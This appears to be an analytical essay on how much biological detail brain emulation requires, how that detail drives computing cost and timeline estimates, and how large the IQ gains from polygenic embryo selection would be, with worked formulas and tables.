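More realistic synapses brought back a rhythm but made the thalamus's share less accurate, so extra detail did not improve every prediction. The wiring made a bigger difference than the dendrites for at least one property, the neurons' preference for lines at particular angles. In the standard model, neurons that prefer the same angle connect more strongly to each other. When the team assigned the connection strengths at random, the neurons lost most of their preference, whether or not the model included dendrites.

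These results provide little evidence about active dendrites, because the compartmental neurons had active ion channels only at the cell body. Models with active dendrites would have taken too long to run. The simplified versions lacked both dendrites and the cell body's ion channels, so the comparison cannot show which omission caused the difference. Arkhipov and colleagues suggest testing point neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley channels to separate the two effects. They add that a different tuning method might have removed the difference.

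In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues extended this work to all the layers of the visual cortex, building two versions of a model with 230,000 neurons. In the detailed version, about 50,000 of the neurons had compartments, according to *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the software. The other version used only point neurons. Each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections, according to the Allen Institute for Brain Science's *About the model*. After tuning, the two versions performed similarly on the distribution of firing rates. This is fairly good evidence that level 4 is enough to predict how often cortical neurons fire during a few seconds of vision.

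### Copying a detailed model

Another approach is to fit a simple model to a detailed one instead of to recordings. Rössert and colleagues did this in 2016 with a model of about 31,000 neurons from the rat cortex. They moved every synapse to the cell body and filtered its current to imitate how a dendrite would have weakened and smoothed it. They then fitted a point neuron to each detailed neuron. The simplified network behaved much like the original in a range of simulated experiments, though it was slightly less prone to synchronised activity. They fitted it for one level of background activity, so it might fail in a very different state, such as a seizure.

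In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained deep networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed model of a rat pyramidal neuron with active dendrites would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well. When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, which let nearby inputs on a branch reinforce one another. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku lacked this effect.

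Copying a neuron this way does not necessarily save computation. The deep network had millions of parameters. If it uses each one about once per simulated millisecond, it needs several billion FLOP/s, around a thousand times as many as a five-compartment neuron. However, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 parameters. That comes to about 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, an eighth of what the synapses need in the five-compartment scenario. If such copies also work inside large networks, an emulation could include dendritic computation without simulating thousands of compartments.

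### Simple units with a fly's wiring

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) models 64 types of neuron in the pathways that a fly uses to detect motion. Each unit has a single voltage and does not spike, like many real neurons in these pathways. The fly's connectome, or wiring map, determined which units connect. The team did not know the properties of the neurons or the strength of a single synapse, so they found these values by training the network to detect motion in videos. Neurons of the same type shared their values, so the network of about 45,000 units had only 734 adjustable parameters.

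The team never fitted the model to recordings of neurons, yet its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This makes it stronger evidence than a model tuned to the activity it is meant to explain. But it covers only one well-defined task, and without a compartmental version of the same circuit for comparison, it cannot show how much better a more detailed model would do.

### Forecasting the activity of a zebrafish brain

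Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record activity in most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses one such recording to test how well models forecast neural activity. The recording covers 71,721 neurons over two hours, while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute.

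The first entries usually beat simple baselines, but when models with the short context predicted half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs did better than a table of each neuron's average response to the same stimulus. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) then used a language model to write and refine forecasting programs. The best program beat all the earlier entries except at predicting a single step ahead.

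These forecasts do not help researchers choose between levels of detail. None of the models uses the fish's wiring, which is still being reconstructed from electron microscope images of the same animal. The recording also captures only about one frame per second, which is too slow to show whether a model gets the timing of spikes right.

Very short forecasts are even easier. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 when predicting each neuron's probability of spiking about a third of a second ahead. But if that probability averaged 2%, a model that always predicted zero would also have an average error of 0.02.

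*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested whether accurate forecasts reveal how a circuit works. The team used a simulated zebrafish, so they knew every connection in the circuit they were trying to recover. The circuit has 36 units and controls how the fish responds to moving stripes. They fitted models to three patterns of motion and held back a fourth.

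The best program from an unrestricted AI search had errors almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods on familiar patterns, but did much worse on the new pattern. It relied on connections that do not exist in the circuit and largely missed the real ones. The team then ran the search again with a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search recovered both fairly accurately and did much better on the new pattern.

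Leaving out the fish's visual input also distorted the ranking, because even the true circuit then made worse forecasts than a simple average of past activity. A test that omits important inputs can therefore rank the right model below a crude one. The simulated circuit has no dendrites or synaptic chemistry, so although the study supports using real wiring, it doesn't show how much detail a model of a real fish needs.

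### What a good match can hide

A model with enough adjustable parameters can produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes a network of 12,500 compartmental neurons, a copy with point neurons, and a third version with just three units, which represented the excitatory neurons, the inhibitory neurons and the outside input. With its parameters adjusted, each version produced a rhythm of about 20 Hz. Matching the rhythm therefore does not show that a model of this network can leave out individual neurons.

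Removing detail without refitting causes the opposite problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. Removing the neurons' branches disrupted the network's activity and impaired crawling. But removing a part from a tuned model will usually make it worse, and a simpler model tuned from the start might have crawled just as well. A fair comparison requires refitting every version and then testing them all under a condition absent from the fitting data, such as silencing a neuron that had been active throughout.

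Copies of detailed models are also limited by what the original includes. The models that Rössert and Beniaguev started from have no long-term plasticity or gene expression, so even a perfect copy could not show whether a brain needs either.

Most of these tests are also far too short to reveal errors in learning. Arkhipov and colleagues left out long-term plasticity because their simulations lasted only a few seconds. A half-minute forecast would also be too short to show the slow drift that a slightly wrong learning rule can cause.

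### The detail-first plan

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy for the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would collect wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individuals, build models that include as much of the data as possible, and then test which details they can omit. Meanwhile, other teams would develop cheaper scanning and better computers for mammals. The results from small animals would guide and help justify the much larger spending that a mammal requires.

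The worm is the best animal for testing the finest levels, because it has only about 5,000 chemical synapses. If the 2008 table is scaled by number of synapses, a proteome model of a worm would need about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a single modern AI chip can supply in theory. Even level 9 would need only about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, three times the speed of El Capitan. But few of the worm's neurons are thought to spike. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so combining one worm's wiring with another's activity could make a good model perform poorly in tests.

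Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons, which communicate by spikes as mammals' neurons do. Microscopes can record about 80% of the larva's brain. Fruit flies have a similar number of neurons and several finished connectomes, but the connectomes and the recordings come from different individual flies. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where one of the plan's co-authors works, reported an estimate that full emulations of both animals could be three to eight years away.

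Recording more animals would be a slow substitute. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, which could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms if the trend held. Even then, the networks would be forecasting activity in undisturbed worms, and their forecasts might not hold when someone switched a neuron off.

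### A decisive experiment

The plan sets no standard for how good a model must be to pass, and Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard criteria. A decisive experiment would set these criteria in advance. It could start with a group of closely related zebrafish larvae that learn, over several days, to avoid a colour paired with a mild shock. Researchers would record each brain's activity in sessions while using light to switch chosen neurons on and off. They would then preserve the brains and map their wiring, receptors, ion channels and peptides.

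Because no new experiments could be run on a fish after it was scanned, an independent group would keep some of the recordings secret, including every response to certain stimuli and perturbations. Modellers would receive the scans and the remaining recordings. They would build versions of the model with neuron populations, point neurons, a few compartments per neuron, hundreds of compartments per neuron, added neuromodulators, and molecules in every compartment. They would fit each version to the same data with the same effort, and submit its predictions before seeing the secret recordings.

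The pass mark should depend on how much the fish's responses vary. If the researchers repeat each perturbation many times, they can estimate the best score a model could get from how well half of the trials predict the other half. No one knows this limit for ZAPBench. The groups might agree that a model passes if it reaches 90% of the limit on the secret perturbations, and that extra detail matters only if it adds at least five percentage points. Some recordings would have to measure voltage rather than calcium. Otherwise, a population model might pass only because the microscope missed the spikes. Voltage imaging has reached tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, but only for short periods.

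Learning has to be tested differently, because a scanned fish cannot learn anything more. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested checking whether an emulation of a trained animal keeps its trained responses. The emulation could then spend several simulated days learning a second task, while siblings of the original fish learn the same two tasks in the same order. It would pass if its learning and forgetting fell within the siblings' range. But a zebrafish grows from about 100,000 neurons to 10 million in three months. To match this growth at a steady rate, the emulation would have to add about 30% more neurons every five days. Adult flies would avoid this problem because their brains have nearly stopped growing, and they can remember a punishment for days.

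The experiment also needs a control. A model might fail because it lacks important biology, or only because the fitting method could not find the right parameters. To tell these apart, the modellers could first run the whole procedure on simulated fish, as Lueckmann and colleagues did, and include some fish whose neurons have compartments and some whose neurons don't. If the results indicated that compartments were needed to model a simulated fish made of point neurons, the procedure would not be reliable on a real fish.

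Existing supercomputers could run most of these tests. A larva with 1,000 synapses per neuron would have a ten-millionth as many synapses as the brain in the 2008 table. By the table's figures, a model with small molecules would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, which El Capitan could supply in theory. A proteome model would need 10^19 FLOP/s, so simulating five days of learning on El Capitan would take about a month. Tests at finer levels would have to wait for faster computers or use the worm instead.

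### What each result would rule out

The table below shows how each result would narrow the published range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s if it carried over to humans. It uses the corrected 2008 figures for levels 4 and 5 and the printed figures for the rest. Finer levels are unnecessary if a coarse model passes, but a coarse model that fails is not detailed enough.

| Result | Levels ruled out | Range left, FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude removed |
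|---|---|---|---|
| Populations fail, point neurons pass | 3 and 5 to 9 | About 10^19 | Nearly 15 |
| Point neurons fail, compartments pass | 3, 4 and 6 to 9 | 10^19 to 10^21 | 13 |
| Compartments pass only with a few added variables for neuromodulators and learning | 3, 4 and 6 to 9 | 10^19 to 10^21 | 13 |
| Only models with molecules in every compartment pass | 3 to 5, 8 and 9 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 14 |
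| Levels 3 to 5 fail, and nobody can test finer ones | 3 to 5 | 10^25 to 10^30 | 10 |
| Every model fails | None with confidence | 10^15 to 10^30 | 0 |

The compartmental rows still span two orders of magnitude because a neuron might need anywhere from five to 10,000 compartments. The first four results would narrow the range by similar amounts, but with different consequences. If point-neuron models passed, the amount of arithmetic would no longer be a serious obstacle to emulating a human brain, but if only molecular models passed, even the low end of the range would be hundreds of times more than all the world's AI chips can supply.

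A pass would be easier to trust than a failure. A model that predicts the effects of many new perturbations and several days of learning is unlikely to be missing much that matters for those behaviours. A model could fail because it lacks necessary detail, but also because of a damaged scan, an unlabelled molecule or poor fitting. If every model failed, bad data would be the most likely explanation. Only repeated failures with better data would suggest that brains lack scale separation.

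### From small animals to mammals

A point-neuron model could pass these tests in a fish and still fail in a human, because human pyramidal neurons weaken distant inputs and produce local spikes in their dendrites, and smaller neurons may do much less of either. Evidence that an animal model needs a particular detail probably applies to humans more reliably, especially if the worm, the fly and the fish all need that detail, because their last common ancestor was also an ancestor of mammals.

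A mistake about dendrites would be one of the smaller ones, changing the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude, compared with another four for adding small molecules to every compartment. The chemistry of synapses may also differ less between species than the shapes of neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the worm's synapses have about half as many kinds of protein on the receiving side as mammals' do. That is a large overlap for such distantly related animals, but tests on worms could not cover the many proteins found only in mammals.

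Researchers will need to do at least some tests in mammals, but nobody can record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it is only about 0.2% of the brain. Many of its inputs come from outside the piece, so a model could fail because of signals that nobody recorded. The retina avoids most of this problem because its main input is light, which experimenters can control completely. It would be a good place to test whether point neurons are enough in a mammal, but researchers would need a circuit such as the hippocampus to test memory.

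## How much of the cost uncertainty comes from the level of detail

If the plausible levels are 4 to 6, the level of detail accounts for roughly half to four-fifths of the uncertainty about what a computer for a human emulation would cost today. The level of detail matters less to a project's total cost if the emulation needs little computing, because the scan then costs more than the computer. In forecasts decades ahead, future computer prices can matter more than the level of detail.

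### Dividing up the uncertainty in running costs

The price of the computer is a product of four numbers:

hardware cost = FLOP/s at the chosen level × running speed × software overhead × price per FLOP/s

A running speed of 1 means real time. Software overhead is the machine speed a program needs in practice divided by the speed calculated from the model's equations. On a logarithmic scale, the product of the four numbers becomes a sum, so their variances add if they vary independently. A number distributed uniformly on that scale over a range of w orders of magnitude has a variance of w²/12, so a range twice as wide contributes four times as much to the total variance.

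| Source of uncertainty | Assumed range | Orders of magnitude | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | 7 | 4.1 | 63% |
| Software | 1/100 to 100 times the calculated need | 4 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Running speed | 100 times slower to 10 times faster than real time | 3 | 0.75 | 12% |
| Hardware prices | A tenth to ten times a typical price | 2 | 0.3 | 5% |

The range for detail uses the printed 2008 figures for levels 4 to 6. The other three ranges are rough judgements. The low end of the software range assumes that skipping silent synapses reduces the computation by a factor of 100, and the high end assumes that a program runs at 1% of the machine's rated speed, as the LineShine simulation did.

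Software can be less efficient than that. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, about 1.7% of the machine's rated speed. If the simulation ran 32 times slower than real time at that speed, it performed about 45 times as many operations as expected from the 2025 inputs for neurons with 500 compartments. Idle hardware and extra operations together explain why it ran more than 2,000 times slower than expected from the simple count. If this run were used as the high end for software, detail's share of the uncertainty would fall to 54%.

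Hardware prices per FLOP/s vary less at any one time. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives prices of about $10,000 for a V100 chip with 10^14 FLOP/s and about $1 billion for the Fugaku supercomputer with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The chip offered about 25 times as many FLOP/s per dollar, partly because its rating is for less precise arithmetic.

Running speed is a choice, so it arguably doesn't belong in the calculation. An emulation that takes 100 hours to simulate each hour of brain activity can run on a much smaller computer. Leaving speed out raises the level of detail's share of the cost uncertainty to 71%.

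The result depends most on which levels are in the running. The next table keeps the other three ranges fixed.

| Levels considered plausible | Orders of magnitude | Detail's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9, the published range | 15 | 89% |
| 4 to 6, as printed | 7 | 63% |
| 4 to 6, with the arithmetic corrected | 5 | 46% |
| 4 and 5, with the arithmetic corrected | 2 | 12% |

If experiments showed that an emulation can leave out molecules, software would become the largest source of uncertainty, with almost half of the variance.

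Assuming a smooth range probably understates the role of detail, because the levels are separate steps with large gaps between them. In his 2014 model, Sandberg drew the required level from a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. Rounding to whole levels and using the printed figures gives a variance of about 10, which raises detail's share of the cost uncertainty to about 80%.

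The four numbers are also not fully independent. Skipping silent synapses saves a lot of computation in a network of point neurons but very little in a model that updates molecules continuously. Better software would therefore reduce the computation needed at the less detailed levels while leaving the more detailed ones almost unchanged. If it cut the corrected spiking figure from 10^19 to 10^17, the gap between levels 4 and 6 would grow from five orders of magnitude back to seven.

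### Adding the cost of the scan

A project must pay for a scan as well as a computer, so its total cost is a sum:

total cost = S + p × F

An H100 chip performs 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s on its ordinary cores at 32-bit precision. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, each FLOP/s costs about $4.5 × 10^−10. Reaching the 10^22 FLOP/s printed in the electrophysiology row would take about 150 million of these chips, which would cost about $4.5 trillion and have about ten times the world's present AI computing capacity. Combining the typical supercomputer price given by Zanichelli and colleagues with El Capitan's speed gives a similar figure, $3.4 trillion.

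The computer and the scan cost the same when F = S/p, which is about 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the cheapest scan, at $4 billion. The table also includes a project that spends $40 billion on scanning and proofreading.

| Computing power, FLOP/s | Example | Computer | Total with a $4 billion scan | Total with $40 billion for scanning and proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | Point neurons, skipping silent synapses | $1 billion | $5 billion | $41 billion |
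| 10^19 | Point neurons, updating every synapse | $4.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $44.5 billion |
| 10^21 | 10,000 compartments per neuron | $450 billion | $454 billion | $490 billion |
| 10^24 | Small molecules in every compartment | $450 trillion | $450 trillion | $450 trillion |

Cutting the computing power from 10^19 to 10^17 FLOP/s lowers the total cost by 41% with the cheaper scan and by 8% with the more expensive one. Raising it from 10^19 to 10^21 multiplies the total by 53 with the cheaper scan and by 11 with the more expensive one. A simpler model therefore saves a modest amount of money below the crossover, but above it the level of detail determines whether anyone can afford the project. The total in the last row is several times the world's annual economic output.

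The computer in the first row costs $1 billion because of memory. The arithmetic alone would need only about 1,500 H100 chips, but each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 2.7 petabytes of synapses takes about 34,000. Those chips supply 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s even if the program can't use it all, so reducing the arithmetic below that level saves no money unless the memory shrinks too. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that storing even one byte for each of 10^15 synapses takes a petabyte.

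Software overhead is the first of three things that could move the crossover. The table assumes that programs run at the chips' full rated speed. If they ran at 1% of that speed, the computer would cost as much as the cheapest scan at a calculated need of only about 10^17 FLOP/s.

The scan may also cost more at finer levels of detail. Suppose a compartmental model needs four imaging passes at $4 billion each. For a five-compartment emulation, imaging would then cost $16 billion and the computer about $6 billion. Nearly all of the extra cost over point neurons would come from the scan, because adding a few compartments hardly changes the cost of the computer.

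Finally, a project might want several copies. They can all use the same scan, but each copy running in real time needs its own computer. Even at the cheapest level of detail, four copies would cost as much to run as the $4 billion scan.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg's 2014 simulation shows how uncertainty about detail affects the date of the first emulation. In each simulated future, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

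arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

| Input | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | At random around detailed electrophysiology |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical prices |
| Start of serious research | Some time in the next 30 years |
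| Success in scanning | Typically about 10 years after the start |
| Success in neuroscience | After the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The hardware date is the first year in which the budget can buy enough computing power for the chosen level of detail. By the variance formula, the thousandfold range of budgets contributes 0.75 to the variance, while the level of detail contributes about 10. The level of detail therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty in how much computing power per dollar a project has to wait for.

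The required level of detail has less influence on the date of emulation than on the cost. Neuroscience was the last requirement to arrive in 35% of futures and scanning in 8%. In those futures the hardware was already good enough, sometimes by an enormous margin, so a more demanding level of detail often would not have delayed the emulation. Emulation also arrived early because the project was fast, well funded or lucky with computer prices, and not only because a coarse model was enough.

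The choice of price curve had a large effect:

| Price curve | Median date | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| S-shaped, older data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

The exponential curve never levels off, but it gives later dates because it follows the slower long-term trend instead of the faster progress after 2000. Switching to it moves the median 51 years later, almost as much as the 55 years between levels 3 and 9 on the 2008 supercomputer trend. Using the older data changes the median by only five years but raises the share of futures in which hardware never becomes good enough from 20% to 51%.

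Sandberg's forecast of computing power per dollar in 2100 has a 90% interval spanning 37 orders of magnitude, far more than any published range for detail. The top of that interval is physically absurd, since a dollar's worth of hardware would exceed a limit on computing power that Sandberg cites for a kilogram of matter. Even with the older data, the interval spans about 14 orders of magnitude. So the level of detail is the main source of uncertainty in the cost of running an emulation now, but probably not at the end of the century.

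The model may still understate the importance of detail, because it assumes that the required level affects only the computing. Sandberg did not include the cost of scanning, and he used the same distribution at every level for the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. A project that had to measure a thousand proteins would probably take longer than one that needed only the wiring. The effect on neuroscience is harder to predict, since finer models need more measurements but less theory about what can be left out.

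### The choice of goal

Some of the variance attributed to the level of detail comes from disagreement about what an emulation is for. Suppose that a generic emulation with fixed synapses needs 10^19 FLOP/s, one that keeps a person's memories needs 10^21, and one that also learns for decades needs 10^23. Each figure could be wrong by up to 1.5 orders of magnitude either way. If the three goals are equally likely, the choice of goal accounts for 78% of the variance. In this invented example, a project could remove much of its uncertainty by stating its goal, without doing any experiments.

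Stating the goal of an emulation would not remove all of the uncertainty. At the 2007 workshop, Fiala and other participants disagreed about the minimum level of detail needed to capture an individual, and the two levels they proposed differ by four orders of magnitude in the printed table. The goal is also hard to separate from the biology, because researchers can only find out which details matter by testing whether a model achieves a particular goal.

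The goal of an emulation can also add costs outside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over whether an emulation needs a copy of the person's own body. Motor skills are tuned to a particular set of limbs and muscles, and hormones affect mood and drives. But people who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants keep their memories and identity. A generic virtual body would need little computing, but reproducing one person's body chemistry would require measurements that a brain scan does not include.

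### Matching the brain without emulating it

Carlsmith's much lower estimates are for a computer that performs cognitive tasks as well as a human brain, by any method. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough with the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. At the H100 price used above, 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $450,000.

Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible from estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse and 1 to 100 operations per spike gives the same range. Carlsmith also compares parts of the brain with artificial systems that do similar work. He treats the comparison with the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range is not much too low. Some models of the retina imply higher figures, but he gives them even less weight.

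Another of Carlsmith's methods uses the brain's energy supply. Permanently erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules (Landauer's principle), so a brain that runs on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An emulation that includes small molecules, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would perform over a thousand operations for each of those bits. This suggests that much of the computation would track chemistry that contributes little to thought, and that a description that needs less computation may exist. The argument provides no way to find that description, and Carlsmith does not consider it conclusive.

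He consulted more than 30 experts, but says that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements. Because the evidence is so thin, experts' answers can also depend largely on where they start. He noticed that some begin with a simple model and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others begin with the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification is safe.

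Carlsmith's estimate is more relevant than any emulation estimate if the goal is only to perform the tasks a brain can perform, but it does not show that a coarse emulation would succeed.

### Data as the bottleneck

In the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the main barrier to better emulations is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded any animal's whole brain at single-cell resolution. Researchers can record up to a million neurons at once, but they can sample each one only about once a second. The number they can record at once has historically doubled about every five years. At that rate, it would take another 82 years to reach the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, although optical methods have recently sped up progress.

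More recordings may not be enough, since circuits with different properties can produce the same activity. Much of the existing data is also hard to get. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5% of it is publicly available.

In the LineShine simulation, Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain. A simple learning rule would have added very little computation.

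The objection is convincing for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an emulation project for a brain with under a million neurons to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with 10,000 compartments per neuron, emulating a fly brain takes only about 10^15 FLOP/s, or $450,000 worth of chips. The level of detail hardly affects that project's computing bill, but it still matters because it determines which measurements the researchers have to make.

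A shortage of data can stop a human brain emulation project even if it isn't the main reason that estimates of the project's computing costs differ. Better data would help settle which biological details matter, and a more detailed model needs more kinds of data.

Data could also affect computing costs, because fitting a model to recordings takes computing that every estimate here leaves out. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much computing to train as it uses to classify one image. If fitting an emulation took a billion times as much computing as simulating one second of brain activity, a machine that can run the emulation in real time would need about 32 years to do it. Finishing in one year would take 32 such machines. They would cost about $140 billion if each ran at 10^19 FLOP/s, and about $14 trillion at 10^21, so a large fitting cost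 would make the level of detail more important.

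## Why estimates for genetic enhancement span a narrower range

According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, brain emulation and genetic enhancement are both likely to lead to greater-than-human intelligence after enough incremental progress. Estimates of the gain from embryo selection, the simplest kind of genetic enhancement, mostly differ by a factor of two or three. This is partly because researchers can measure the numbers they need, but mainly because embryo selection attempts much less than emulation does.

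### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory. Technicians can take a few cells from each embryo, read its genetic variants and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. The clinic then transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb without altering its DNA.

The average gain over picking an embryo at random is:

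gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × r × 15/√2 IQ points

Here n is the number of embryos, r is the correlation between the score and intelligence, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The √2 is there because the embryos are siblings. The variance of scores within a family is only about half the variance in the population, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of about √2.

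The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 1.54 × 0.2 × 10.6, or about 3 points. With a correlation of 0.45, it is about 7 points. The last column of the table assumes a perfect genetic score and a trait with half its variation due to genes, which makes the correlation about 0.71.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | r = 0.2 | r = 0.45 | r = 0.71 |
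|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 15 | 24 |

The largest gain in the table is only 20 times the smallest, although the number of embryos varies 500-fold. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) puts the gain from 1,000 embryos at only 1.7 times the gain from ten. That ratio seems to come from an approximate formula, in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. Calculating the expected maxima exactly gives a ratio of 2.1, which is still small for 990 more embryos.

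None of the inputs can vary much. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 by definition. A typical IVF cycle yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. The correlation, r, cannot exceed the square root of the trait's heritability, which is the share of its variation that genetic differences account for. Karavani and colleagues use a heritability of 0.6 to 0.8 for IQ, which puts the upper limit on r between 0.77 and 0.89.

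### Testing the score on siblings

The correlation is the easiest input to exaggerate, because a score can predict well across the population but poorly within a family. *Questions and answers on our paper*, by Carmi Lab, the group behind the 2019 study, explains that scores partly pick up ancestry and the home environment parents create. Siblings share both, so neither helps in choosing between embryos.

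UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine quotes the researcher Emily Merchant as saying that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings. The correlation is the square root of the variance explained, so it falls from 0.39 to 0.22. If an intelligence score were equally accurate, a couple choosing among ten embryos would expect to gain 6.3 IQ points based on the first correlation, but would gain 3.7 on average.

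Scores for intelligence itself seem to have the same problem. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that they explain at most 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. According to a forum summary of the study, about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. If that means half of the explained variance, the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls from 5.4 points to 3.8.

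Researchers can already check this by comparing adult siblings, who provide a natural experiment because chance decides which of a parent's variants each child inherits. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, differences in ancestry or upbringing between families cannot explain it.

Correcting for measurement error in the intelligence test, by contrast, raises the predicted gain. A short test is a noisy measure of ability, which makes a genetic score look less accurate than it is. Suppose that siblings' genetic scores correlate at 0.35 with a test whose reliability is 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variance in test results reflects real differences in ability. Dividing 0.35 by the square root of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.45 with ability itself. The correction is standard, but it raises the predicted gain by 29%, so a company's choice of reliability figure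 matters almost as much as some of the disputes about the genetics.

### Published estimates

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that selection alone might have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), their simulation of 10 million couples gave a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. It assumed that the genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the clinic can rank the embryos perfectly. These assumptions correspond to the r = 0.71 column of the table, so 11.5 points is an upper limit under them, not a forecast for any real score.

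*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, lowered the ceiling to 9 points because common genetic variants explained only about a third of the variance in existing test scores. The best polygenic score available in 2016 would have allowed a gain of about 3 points.

Karavani and colleagues tested the formula on simulated embryos, which they made by recombining the genomes of real people. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ in a group of young Greek men. The average gain was about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, close to what the formula predicts.

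Companies now give higher figures. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the gain from Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports 6 to 9 points for a predictor that Herasight launched in 2025. With a correlation of 0.45, a couple would need six embryos to gain 6 points and about 20 to gain 9.

A third company, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a difference of 14.3 points in September 2026. This headline number is misleading because, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out, it is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and reported that it explained about 19% of the variance. That makes r about 0.44, for which the formula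 gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound.

Other commentators are less optimistic. *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that current models explain 5% to 10% of cognitive differences and might yield 3 to 4 points. The formula gives almost exactly this range for five embryos. Sceptics and companies therefore disagree more about the inputs than about the method. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also calculates the benefit from the variation within a family and the score's accuracy within families.

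### What the average leaves out

The gain is an average over many families, and any one child's IQ could differ widely from it. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case, in which a future polygenic score explains 15% of the variance in IQ and parents of average IQ choose the best of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the population average.

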